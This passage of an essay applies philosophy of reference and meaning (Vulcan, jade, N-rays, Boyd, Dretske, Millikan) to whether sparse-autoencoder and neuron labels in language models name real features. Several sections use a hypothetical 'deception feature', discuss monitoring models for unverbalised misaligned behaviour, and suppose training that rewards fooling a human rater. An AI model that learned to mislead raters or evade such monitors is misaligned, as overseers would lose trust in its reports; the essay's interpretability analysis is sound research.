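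Field (1973), in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference*, had already proposed a different treatment, for the word "mass" as Newton's followers used it. In the theory of relativity two quantities have a claim to this name. Rest mass, m₀, is the same for every observer. Relativistic mass, m, grows with a body's speed v:

m = m₀ / √(1 − v²/c²)

where c is the speed of light. At 60 per cent of the speed of light the square root is 0.8, so a body with a rest mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. Newtonians believed that mass is momentum divided by velocity, which is true only of relativistic mass. They also believed that a body's mass is the same at every speed, which is true only of rest mass.

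According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Field held that "mass" partially referred to both quantities and did not determinately refer to either. On this view, a Newtonian sentence is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is therefore true, while "A body's mass is the same at every speed" is neither true nor false, which is a strange result for a central belief of Newtonian physics. Physicists now usually reserve "mass" for rest mass, and one could argue that Newtonians meant this too and were wrong about momentum.

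Each account suits its own example better than the other's. Partial reference requires at least two real candidates, but Priestley's term could refer only to oxygen or to nothing. Kitcher's method requires occasions when a speaker was clearly dealing with one candidate, but the two masses were practically equal at the speeds Newtonians could study.

### Jade

The word "jade" covers two real minerals: nephrite, a silicate of calcium and magnesium, and jadeite, a silicate of sodium and aluminium. According to Longy, in *Do we need two notions of natural kind*, "jade" was used just like the name of a single natural kind until the 1860s, when chemical analysis separated the two.

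Putnam mentioned jade as a word that had always covered two minerals, nephrite and jadeite, because Chinese speakers did not distinguish them. LaPorte, in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that he had the history wrong. As Metapsychology's review of the book explains, the Chinese word had applied only to nephrite for thousands of years when Chinese speakers encountered jadeite in the late eighteenth century. Carvers could feel that it was a different stone, and people at first called it "new jade", but in time they treated both as jade.

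This is close to a real-life Twin Earth, but speakers did not do what Putnam's theory would suggest. If "jade" had always meant whatever shares the inner make-up of the old samples, jadeite should have counted as false jade, however much it looked like the real thing. LaPorte concludes that the old word was vague, so before jadeite arrived there was no fact about whether it would count. Speakers refined the word's meaning to include jadeite rather than discovering that it was jade.

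They could have decided otherwise. The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews observes that experts follow no consistent policy in such decisions, since they sometimes press the public to change how it uses a word, but with "jade" they concluded that the word covers two natural kinds. Longy finds LaPorte's analysis unsatisfactory and wants to separate scientific kinds from common ones, which would let jade be one kind for a carver and two for a chemist.

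Calling both nephrite and jadeite "jade" does little harm in a jeweller's shop, but it causes trouble when someone studies one sample and draws conclusions about the rest. Nephrite has a density of about 3.0 grams per cubic centimetre and jadeite about 3.3, so even a careful measurement of "the density of jade" would be wrong for one of the two minerals.

### N-rays

In 1903 the French physicist René Blondlot announced a new form of radiation, which he named N-rays after Nancy, where he worked. They supposedly made a small spark or a patch of phosphorescent paint glow slightly brighter, and observers judged the change by eye. Dozens of scientists, including Jean Becquerel, replicated his results, according to Tes' *Historic Blunders*. Many other skilled physicists saw no change in brightness.

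The American physicist Robert Wood visited the laboratory in September 1904 and described what he saw in a letter to *Nature*, *The n-Rays* (Wood, 1904). In one experiment, an aluminium prism was supposed to spread the rays into a spectrum, and the experimenter located its bright and dark bands by moving a thin line of luminous paint. Wood reported that he removed the prism in the dark and the experimenter still found the bands in the same places. He also asked the experimenter and his assistant to tell, from the screen alone, which way round he had placed the prism, and they were wrong in all three trials. This second test is much weaker evidence than the first, because someone guessing between left and right would be wrong three times running once in eight attempts.

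Another demonstration used a steel file, which supposedly gave off N-rays that sharpened the observer's sight. Wood secretly replaced it with a piece of wood of the same size and shape, and his colleague still saw the improvement.

Blondlot's laboratory also had photographs, which look like more objective evidence. Wood pointed out that the spark varied in brightness by about 25 per cent, and that the experimenter built up the two images by shifting the plate by hand every five seconds. Someone who knew which image should be brighter could easily expose it for slightly longer without meaning to. Wood proposed a better test with two sealed screens that differed only in the paper inside. One held wet paper, which was said to block N-rays, and the other held dry paper, which was said to let them through. One person would choose the screen and keep a record, while another, who did not know the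 choice, exposed a dozen or more plates.

The name "N-rays" was less empty than "Vulcan", because observers in different laboratories reported a pattern that they really seemed to see. But the pattern came from the observers and their procedure, so they could still report it after its supposed cause was removed. Replication did not help, because the people who repeated the experiment used the same faulty procedure.

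### Success without reference

N-rays never led to anything useful, so usefulness might separate real things from imaginary ones. Many scientific realists hold a similar view, arguing that the success of our best theories would be a miracle unless the theories were roughly true and their central terms referred to real things.

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, tested this against history. He counted a theory as successful if it explained a broad range of things and its predictions came true. His best example is the optical aether, the supposed medium of light waves. Augustin Fresnel's theory of light made the surprising and correct prediction that a bright spot would appear in the middle of a circular disc's shadow. Yet physicists now believe there is no aether. Laudan's list of successful theories whose central terms failed to refer also includes phlogiston, caloric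 (a supposed fluid of heat) and the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy. He guessed there were half a dozen such theories for every successful one whose terms do refer.

That ratio is only a guess, and few theories on the list predicted anything as impressive as Fresnel's spot. But a few good cases are enough to show that we can't infer from a theory's success that its terms refer to real things. Laudan argued that a theory whose terms do refer can also be unsuccessful. Eighteenth-century atomic theory was about things that exist, but it explained so little that most chemists abandoned it.

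A realist could retreat to the claim that *some* of a successful theory's terms refer. Fresnel's calculation depended on light behaving as a wave, but arguably not on the existence of a medium. Laudan replies that this gives up most of what realists wanted, since they took a theory's success to support everything it asserts, including its deepest claims. Success would no longer show which of the theory's terms refer.

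Clyde Hardin and Alexander Rosenberg offered a bolder reply in *In Defense of Convergent Realism* (1982). They suggested that a term can refer if something real fills the causal role that the theory gave to its supposed referent. The electromagnetic field fills much of the role given to the aether, so on their view "aether" referred to the field all along. In *Realism without the Real* (1984), Laudan objected that this is far too tolerant. Aristotle explained falling bodies by their natural place and Descartes explained them by vortices, yet on this view both referred to Newton's gravity. Laudan argued that a theory can address the same problem as a later one without sharing its entities.

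The role account has the same trouble with Vulcan. If the role is just "what makes Mercury's perihelion advance", then "Vulcan" refers to curved spacetime. A defender can add that the role was for a planet, but by the same standard the aether's role was for a medium, which the electromagnetic field is not. The answer depends on how much of the old description belongs to the role, a question that causal descriptivists also have difficulty with. Bishop (2003), in *The pessimistic induction, the flight to reference and the metaphysical zoo*, observes that the debate over Laudan's list has become stuck on whether the terms refer. Both sides can agree on what Fresnel's theory got right and wrong, which for most purposes is more useful to know than whether its terms refer.

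### What exposed each failure

A check that exposes one kind of failure can miss another. Rechecking Le Verrier's arithmetic would not have shown that Vulcan didn't exist. Both kinds of jade would pass a blind test like Wood's because both exist, so the test would not reveal that one name covers two minerals.

| Failure | What exposed it | What it would look like for a feature label |
|---|---|---|
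| Nothing there (Vulcan) | Astronomers looked for the planet itself, by a route that did not depend on the effect it was meant to explain | Researchers speak of "the deception mechanism" to explain a model's false statements, but no part of the model fills that role |
| Reference that varies with use ("dephlogisticated air") | Chemists found that the gas in the vessel did not fit the description built into its name | "The deception feature" means an entry that is active on texts about lying in one paragraph, and the cause of the model's own lies in the next |
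| Several things under one name (jade) | Chemists analysed samples that passed the everyday tests | "Deception" covers two unrelated processes, so findings about one do not carry over to the other |
| An artefact of the instrument (N-rays) | Wood removed the supposed cause without telling the observers, and they reported the same effect | The SAE or the labelling procedure produces the pattern behind the label, and would produce one just as convincing from a network with random weights |

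## Is there a real thing in the model for the name to attach to?

An index number such as 7051 identifies only an entry in an SAE's dictionary, but many researchers hoped that each entry would match a real part of the model. Lewis Smith's *The "Strong" Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong* (2024) criticises the assumption behind this hope, which is roughly that a network's activations consist entirely of discrete features, each with one meaning and its own direction. If that were true, a good enough SAE could list all the features, and every correct label would name one of them.

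For a label to apply, the model only has to contain something that fits that label, whether or not the rest of its activations break down neatly.

### What would make a feature real

Richard Boyd, a philosopher of science, proposed a standard that suits this more modest demand. In *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds* (1991), he described many natural kinds as clusters of properties that occur together because some mechanism keeps them together. Robins, for example, share a song, a way of nesting and a red breast, and they continue to share them because they descend from robins and breed with each other. No single property is essential, so a robin without a red breast is still a robin. Because of this mechanism, what we learn from some robins is a fair guide to the next one. By contrast, knowing that snow and chalk are both white tells us nothing about their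 other properties.

For a feature, the properties in the cluster would be the texts on which it is active, the parts of the model that drive it, and its effects on later layers. By Boyd's standard, the feature is real if these properties occur together in new cases and the trained model causes this. They might instead occur together because of how the SAE works, or because of regularities in the text that any network would pass along.

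### The same model with a different seed

Training an SAE starts from random weights, which depend on a number called the seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs, each with a dictionary of 32,768 entries, on one layer of the small model Pythia-160M. They used the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. They then paired entries across the two dictionaries to make the pairs as similar as possible overall, measured by cosine similarity, which is 1 for arrows that point the same way and 0 for arrows at right angles. They counted an entry as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 on both.

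Only 42 per cent of the entries were shared. For a larger dictionary, trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent.

Some features turn up in nearly every training run and others in hardly any. For their next experiment, Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs in all, and about 35 per cent of the entries in a typical dictionary appeared in none of the other eight. If every feature had the same chance of being caught, an entry would be missing from any one other dictionary with probability 0.58, and from all eight with probability 0.58⁸, or about 1 per cent. Someone who believes in the features therefore can't explain the differences between runs just by saying that the model has more features than a dictionary has room for and each run catches a different sample, with every feature equally likely to be caught. The features that seldom turn up could be rare ones from an enormous supply, or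 accidents of a single training run.

Labels don't distinguish these possibilities very well. Shared entries had better label scores on average, but one unshared entry, for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, scored 0.87. The entry paired with it in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words.

The share also depends on how researchers train the SAE. It rose with longer training and fell as dictionaries grew. SAEs with the sparsity penalty described earlier agreed more than the newer TopK design, which simply keeps a set number of the strongest entries. Earlier studies of GPT-2, with smaller dictionaries and the older design, had found that more than 90 per cent of features were shared. Song and colleagues (2025), in the position paper *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in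 SAEs*, argue that researchers should measure agreement between runs routinely. With suitable design choices they reached an average similarity of 0.80 even for TopK SAEs. (This is an average over pairs, so it is not comparable with the 42 per cent.)

But agreement between SAEs can come from how they were trained. Paulo and Belrose mention another team that used a public collection of SAEs to match features between neighbouring layers of Gemma 2, with good results. According to the collection's makers, every SAE in it started from the same seed, which probably explains some of the agreement. Features that recur across independent seeds are better evidence because a shared seed can't be the cause, but the sparsity penalty still could be.

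### What the sparsity penalty does to features

Using a larger dictionary does not produce a final list of features either. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). They trained eight SAEs on the same layer of GPT-2, with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 entries.

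The test for completeness was to add entries from a larger dictionary to a smaller one. If the reconstruction improved, the smaller dictionary had been missing something. If it got worse, the smaller dictionary already covered what the new entries represented, and the reconstruction now counted it twice. Both happened often. For example, the dictionary with 1,536 entries had an entry for the phrase "make sure" that had no counterpart in the dictionary with 768.

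Researchers tested whether dictionary entries were atomic by training another SAE on the directions of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. This SAE split the direction for Albert Einstein into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that begin with a capital E. When a language model was given the labels of an entry's parts and five candidate labels for the whole, it chose correctly 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing. However, the parts captured only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions, and because they came from an SAE, the doubts about SAEs apply to them too. A model might also use both "Einstein" and "scientist", reading each from the same activation, even though a dictionary that added up both would count part of that activation twice.

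Leask and colleagues use an example to show why a larger dictionary can be further from the model's own units. Suppose a model represents three colours and three shapes, with the arrow (1, 0) for blue and (0, 1) for square. A blue square is then (1, 1). A dictionary with both arrows reconstructs it exactly with two strengths of 1, for a sparsity penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with one arrow for "blue square", (0.71, 0.71), also reconstructs it exactly, but with a single strength of 1.41 and a penalty of 1.41λ. If the dictionary has enough room, training therefore favours nine entries, one for each combination, although the model has only six features.

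The same arithmetic can leave gaps in a feature. The word "short" starts with S, so an SAE can lower its penalty by building "starts with S" into its entry for "short" and leaving the general "starts with S" entry inactive on that word. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*. In an SAE for Gemma 2 2B, they found that entry 6510 was active on most words that start with S. Its F1 score, which counts both false alarms and misses and is 1 for a perfect detector, was 0.81. But it was inactive on "short", where entry 1085 was active instead.

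The model still encoded the letter. When the researchers switched off entries one at a time, entry 1085 had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to give the first letter of "short". The effect disappeared once they removed the part of entry 1085's arrow along the "starts with S" direction.

They also reproduced absorption in artificial data, where they knew the true features. When the four features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them perfectly. When the second feature occurred only together with the first, the SAE's entry for the first stopped responding whenever the second was present. Absorption appeared in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on a language model, and changing the dictionary's size or sparsity did not eliminate it.

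By Boyd's standard, "starts with S" is a good name for something in Gemma 2 but a bad name for entry 6510, because the model groups "short" with the other S words and the SAE separates it from them. Similarly, if a dictionary has a separate entry for forged invoices, its general "deception" entry may not activate on them, and a researcher would not discover this gap by reading the passages on which that entry is most active.

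### Features from a network that has learned nothing

Some structure in a model's activations comes from the text itself, because words repeat and certain words tend to occur together. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested how much of a label's success this structure could explain. They replaced the weights of Pythia models with random numbers, trained SAEs on the resulting activations, and had a language model label 100 features from each SAE. To score a label, they marked tokens in passages and asked a language model whether the marks showed where the feature was active.

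In the largest model, with 6.9 billion weights, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained one, though in the smallest models the trained network did better. As a control, the researchers gave the trained network a new random vector for each token every time it appeared, and the labels scored barely better than chance. The random networks had kept the identity of each token, which was enough for an SAE to find features that a language model could describe.

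Heap and colleagues found that the trained and random networks also differed in how widely each feature's activity was spread over different tokens. In the random networks, features were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth, whereas in the trained networks they spread over more tokens in later layers. A feature for a single word may therefore be a regular cluster that training did not create. It is much harder to see how a random network could produce something like the Golden Gate Bridge feature, which responds to photographs as well as text.

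*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares such results to a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The standard analysis at the time did not correct for the large number of comparisons it made. According to the paper, several interpretability methods, including causal ones, can likewise produce plausible explanations of random networks.

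In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomised part of the SAE rather than the model. In one version, each direction in a dictionary for Gemma 2 2B had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These dictionaries did about as well as normal ones, scoring 0.87 against 0.90 for labels and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing facts in the model.

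This is less damaging than it sounds, because training still had plenty of room to find real structure. Two random arrows in the 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, but an arrow held at a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still reach 0.6 with any arrow at right angles to that direction. When the researchers fixed the arrows completely, the editing score fell to about 0.6. Even then, the best single entry identified things like the topic of a news story about as well as in a normal SAE, perhaps because a few of the tens of thousands of random entries will match any topic by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict on SAEs.

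Their experiment with artificial data is more worrying. They built activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, so that the strong feature hypothesis was true by construction. Some features were common and others very rare, as in real text. Three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features, although they captured 71 per cent of the variance. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered features were common. If the model has a mechanism for deception that it seldom uses, an SAE could easily miss it.

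### Features with more than one dimension

Some of what a model represents may not fit on a single arrow at all. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle. In an idealised version, with Monday as day 0, day k lies at the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

With the days of the week evenly spaced around a circle, "two days later" means turning two-sevenths of the way around, which takes Saturday to Monday without a special rule for the end of the week. A single direction could not represent the days this way, because different days can share the same value. Along the horizontal axis, for example, Tuesday and Sunday are both at 0.62.

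Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from a pair of ordinary features, since both have two coordinates. They call a feature reducible if rotating and shifting the axes can split it into parts that vary independently or parts that are never active together. They give the latitude and longitude of places as an example of the first kind and breeds of dog as an example of the second. The circle splits in neither way, because a day's horizontal position leaves at most two possible vertical positions.

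An SAE splits the circle into many entries with similar directions, and no single entry corresponds to "day of the week". The researchers found the circle by grouping these entries. They then intervened on the circles in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models did calendar arithmetic, and concluded that the models compute with them. This is the kind of evidence Boyd's standard requires, since the way later layers use the circle explains why the order of the days and the arithmetic go together.

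Whether the model represents the days of the week as a circle is now in dispute. Activations sometimes fall between two days, which might mean that the model represents times in between, or only that the preceding text has shifted the whole pattern. To test these explanations, *Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) takes 32,799 passages that end in a weekday and replaces that word with each of the seven days in turn, so that any difference within a set comes from the day alone. The paper argues against the circle. If it is right, the days may be closer to seven separate directions than to one continuous feature.

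### Back to neurons

Neurons are part of the model from the start, unlike SAE entries and circles, which researchers have to construct. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, 2023), Bricken, Templeton and colleagues decided against using neurons as their units of analysis because so many seemed to respond to unrelated things. They cited a neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

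In October 2026 Cammarata, one of the researchers behind the early image work, reversed this judgement in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the company Goodfire. Cammarata argues that researchers misread the famous examples, including a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. In that circuit, a car feature seemed to spread over unrelated dog neurons so that later neurons could put it back together. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

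Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements in architecture but the same size and data. In the last layer, 99 to 100 per cent of the new version's neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. This suggests that the original was so confusing because it was poorly trained, not because it had too few neurons. A preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B treated each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles" and found that about 90 per cent of the poles had one main function.

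The 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who has watched the neuron develop. Shared history also helps to define a species, but it can connect things that now have little in common, such as the current meaning of "silly" and its old meaning, "blessed". Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and says the figure changes depending on how weak activations are treated.

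Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tests a single model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, in more detail. When the researchers set the weakest 92.2 per cent of the neuron activations they studied to zero, the model's prediction error rose by only 2.9 per cent. AI agents also wrote descriptions of neurons, and a language model used these to predict with 95 per cent accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage. But the test was lenient because the comparison was with random text. The label "references to coffee" might pass even if the neuron also fired on coffins, because random passages seldom mention them. The researchers accept that some neurons have several unrelated roles.

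*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines both what makes a neuron fire and what it contributes to the output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John", which the neuron's automated label does not mention. In the sampled cases, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained for the purpose.

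Neurons do well on one part of Boyd's standard. A neuron's incoming weights and the vector it adds to the residual stream are fixed parts of the model, so its inputs and effects are linked regardless of what anyone calls them. But this does not guarantee that an English word fits the result. "John" names a string of letters here, and the neuron apparently responds to it whichever John is meant. Showing that superposition is wrong would not vindicate neurons either, because, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains, a neuron can respond to several things without superposition. For instance, a model might store its features at right angles to each other but in directions that don't line up with the neurons' axes.

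Experiments that compare the units directly have given mixed results. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that neurons described a language model's computations as sparsely as SAE features did. But *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that in AlexNet, an older image model, neurons did worse than principal components, the directions along which activations vary most.

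Even if every neuron had a clear label, a mechanism for deception might consist of thousands of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied Goodfire's limit of 2.9 per cent extra error to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token, but a larger number. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 per cent while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The post does not test the claim that 90 per cent of poles have one job.

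### Reality without a single list

Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a list of the features the model truly uses. Kola Ayonrinde and Louis Jaburi take a more realist view in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025). They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations, which researchers can extract and understand. On their view, an explanation can be faithful or unfaithful to a particular network, just as an account of how a clock works can be wrong even if it predicts the time correctly.

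These positions are compatible if there is no single correct list of features. Boyd did not think that nature comes with such a list. Biologists group animals by ancestry and ecologists group them by diet, and both groupings support predictions because a different mechanism underlies each. In the same way, "Einstein" and "scientist" could both be real features of a model, and so could the neurons that carry them. Seed dependence and absorption are good evidence that an SAE's dictionary is not the one correct list of a model's features, but they don't settle whether any particular entry corresponds to something real.

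Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from breaking whole models down into components. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, attributes the change mainly to the need for safety work that produces results sooner, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour that they do not put into words. This work doesn't require a complete list of components, but each name it uses must still refer to something in the model. The name "deception" might not, even if Ayonrinde and Jaburi are right about networks in general. A model might mislead people by copying a common error in one case, flattering the user in another and following a plan in a third. If these cases had no mechanism in common, each would have its own explanation to extract, but there would be no single deception mechanism for the name to refer to.

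## Why do the same activations fit several labels?

A feature can meet Boyd's standard, because the same texts always activate it and it always has the same effects on later layers, and still fit several English labels equally well. Neuroscientists studying frogs' eyes faced this problem decades before anyone labelled features in language models.

### What the frog's eye reports

In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain* (1959), Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues recorded the activity of single fibres in the frog's optic nerve, which runs from the eye to the brain. The frog faced the inside of a 14-inch aluminium hemisphere, and the researchers moved small objects over that surface with a magnet held outside.

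Earlier physiologists had worked mainly with small spots of light. From that evidence, H. K. Hartline had sorted the fibres into those that respond when a light comes on, when it goes off, or both. Lettvin and colleagues suspected that such findings could be true but misleading, so they tried a much wider range of stimuli, including prey. One group of fibres behaved just like Hartline's first type when a light came on over a high-contrast scene, but the wider tests showed that these fibres respond to sharp edges.

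A second group of fibres responded to small dark objects, but not to a change in lighting or to the straight edge of a large object. These fibres stayed silent when the researchers waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, but responded strongly when a fly-sized object moved across the photograph. When the researchers fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together, the response disappeared. Lettvin and colleagues called these fibres "net convexity detectors" because they respond to the curved boundary of an object, but admitted they had been tempted to call them "bug perceivers".

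The frog's behaviour doesn't settle which name is better. A frog will leap at any small moving object, and it will starve among dead flies because they don't move. So the signal might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or that something small and dark is moving, which in a pond nearly always go together. Lettvin and colleagues named each fibre after the quality that excites it most, roughly as automated labelling does, but that doesn't settle the name here because what excites this fibre most fits all three descriptions.

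### The disjunction problem

The simplest theory of what a signal means is that it means whatever reliably goes with it. Fred Dretske gave this idea an exact form in 1981: a signal carries the information that something is so only if, given the signal, the probability that it is so is 1. Now suppose that flies cause 90 out of every 100 of the frog's signals and lead pellets cause the other 10. Then

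P(fly | signal) = 0.9

P(fly or pellet | signal) = 1

By Dretske's definition, the signal carries the information "fly or pellet", not "fly". But if the signal means "fly or pellet", a frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Someone can explain away any apparent error by widening the signal's meaning to cover it. A researcher can protect a feature's label from refutation in the same way. If a "deception" feature is also active on conjuring tricks, the researcher can rename it "deception or conjuring", and the new label will fit both cases.

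A theory of meaning therefore has to allow for error. Dretske, Ruth Millikan, Karen Neander and Jerry Fodor each proposed a way to do this, and their proposals give different answers for features that come from training. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, mentions an image classifier that may tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Suppose one unit in such a network drives the answer "wolf", and in the training photographs every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Does activity in the unit mean "wolf" or "snow"?

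Dretske at first held that a signal's meaning depends only on what it carried information about while the system was learning. If something else sets it off later, that is an error. This rule can't settle whether the unit in the wolf example means "wolf" or "snow", because during training it carried perfect information about both. Fodor added that the rule depends on which examples happened to be in the training set, since a husky in snow would have set the unit off during training too if the set had included one. Dretske later tied a signal's meaning to the reason learning gave it control over behaviour. Training strengthened the unit's link to the answer "wolf" because that answer was right when there was a wolf. On this version the unit means "wolf", and it makes an error when it responds to a husky in snow.

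Millikan reaches the same conclusion by starting from the mechanism that uses the signal. She asks what had to be true for that mechanism to do its job in the way that explains why it exists. Catching small dark things helped the frog's ancestors only when those things were edible, so the signal means "frog food". The later layers of the classifier reduced its errors only when a wolf was there, so the unit means "wolf". Critics object that this credits a frog with information its eye cannot obtain.

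Neander instead looks at what produces the signal. Evolution shaped the frog's eye to respond to small dark moving things, and a biologist explaining how the frog's vision works needs to describe the signal in those terms. When a frog snaps at a pellet, its eyes are working properly, but what it catches is useless. Training likewise shaped the classifier's earlier layers to respond to snow, so on this view the unit means "snow".

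Fodor's theory determines what a signal means without referring to its history. Flies set off the frog's signal only because small dark moving things do. If the eye stopped responding to small dark moving things, it would miss flies too, but if flies became pale and the eye missed them, pellets would still set off the signal. Fodor called this asymmetric dependence, and held that a signal means the thing on which its other causes depend. By this test, the frog's signal means "small dark moving thing" and the unit means "snow". Philosophers have argued at length about what makes such dependences hold, but researchers can at least check for them in a network, for example by pasting a wolf onto grass and seeing whether the unit still responds.

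"Snow" is the better label for predicting when the unit will next be active, while "wolf" helps explain why training gave the unit its influence over the answer.

On Millikan's account, directions in two models could respond to the same texts but deserve different names because the models were trained differently. Suppose that a language model's first training, which rewards it for predicting the next token, produced a direction that is active on passages about swindlers. We should ask what had to be true for the direction to help later layers predict the text. The answer is probably that the passage was about deceit, so words like "pretended" were likely to follow. That has nothing to do with whether the model misleads anyone. But if later training rewarded replies that fooled a human rater, a direction that helped to produce those replies might then have the function of misleading people.

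Training rewards a sparse autoencoder (SAE) for reconstructing a model's activations with few active dictionary entries. If an entry itself has a function, it is to help reconstruct those activations. According to theories that base meaning on training history, the entry means something like "deception" only if it matches something that the model's own training shaped.

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, divides theories of this kind into those based on information, meaning what a state correlates with, and those based on use, meaning what effects the state has. These are close to the input claim and the output claim. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract concepts such as democracy. Use works better for abstract concepts but often leaves several possible meanings. Many theories therefore now combine the two. Deception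 is abstract, so we should expect the passages that activate a feature to be a poorer guide to "deception" than to "Golden Gate Bridge".

### Gavagai and grue

Any finite set of examples fits more than one description. The disjunction problem is one case of this difficulty, and the qua problem is another, which arises when someone names a thing by pointing. W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", "undetached part of a rabbit" or "brief stage in the life of a rabbit". Pointing at more rabbits won't help, because wherever there is a rabbit there are also rabbit parts and rabbit stages.

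In Nelson Goodman's example about prediction, a thing is "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before a chosen future date, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. The two descriptions fit all the evidence equally well, but they imply different colours for emeralds first examined after that date.

Goodman's puzzle still matters even though nobody would seriously label a feature "deception until next January and flattery afterwards", because ordinary labels can also fit the same data. In the wolf example, "wolf" and "snow" applied to the same training photographs and differed only on new ones.

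David Lewis responded to puzzles like these by arguing that some properties are more natural than others, because the things that share them really are alike. Green things resemble each other more than grue things do, and being a rabbit is a more natural property than being an undetached rabbit part. Lewis held that when several meanings fit the way people use a word, the most natural one is the best candidate for what the word means.

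This is persuasive for emeralds but harder to apply to a neural network. A language model works with tokens, and a string of letters may be a much simpler property for it than a drink or a crime. If so, a labeller that prefers whatever seems natural to people will confidently choose the wrong description. Freiesleben concludes that networks probably learn a mixture of human and non-human concepts, and cites work on image classifiers that rely on textures people don't use.

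### One neuron, two datasets

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi and colleagues looked for the sentences that most activated individual neurons in BERT, an early language model. The sentences for a neuron often seemed to share a simple concept, but the apparent concept changed when the researchers repeated the experiment on the same model with different text. *Investigating the Encoding of Words in BERT's Neurons using Feature Textualization* (2023) describes the concepts that a neuron seemed to encode in different datasets as entirely unrelated.

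A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that a neuron's activation is

0.6x + 0.8y

where x measures how much a sentence is about sport and y how formal it is. In a collection of chatty match reports, y is always close to zero, so the top sentences are the ones with the most sport in them. In a collection of contracts, x is zero and the top sentences are the most formal. A labeller would write "sport" in one case and "formal language" in the other. Each label would be accurate for its own collection, and neither would describe the neuron.

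Bolukbasi and colleagues therefore distinguish directions that track a concept across all text from directions that track it only within one dataset, and recommend that researchers use several datasets. One large mixed collection may also help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues this for its own study of neurons that promote one particular next token. Its examples came from the Pile, which combines many smaller datasets, and each set of top examples included text from at least two of them. The paper concedes that the illusion could still occur if a neuron reached its maximum activation in only one kind of text. Mixing text also does not separate properties that occur together everywhere, like flies and food in a pond.

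### Coffee, coffins and poison

Ronge and colleagues, who found the coffee feature that is active on "coffin", studied Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and a public set of SAEs called Llama Scope. The set has one SAE for each of the model's 32 layers, and each SAE has about 32,000 features. An OpenAI model, o4-mini, had written the labels. The researchers chose features with clear labels, tested them on short texts of their own, and then used them to steer the model.

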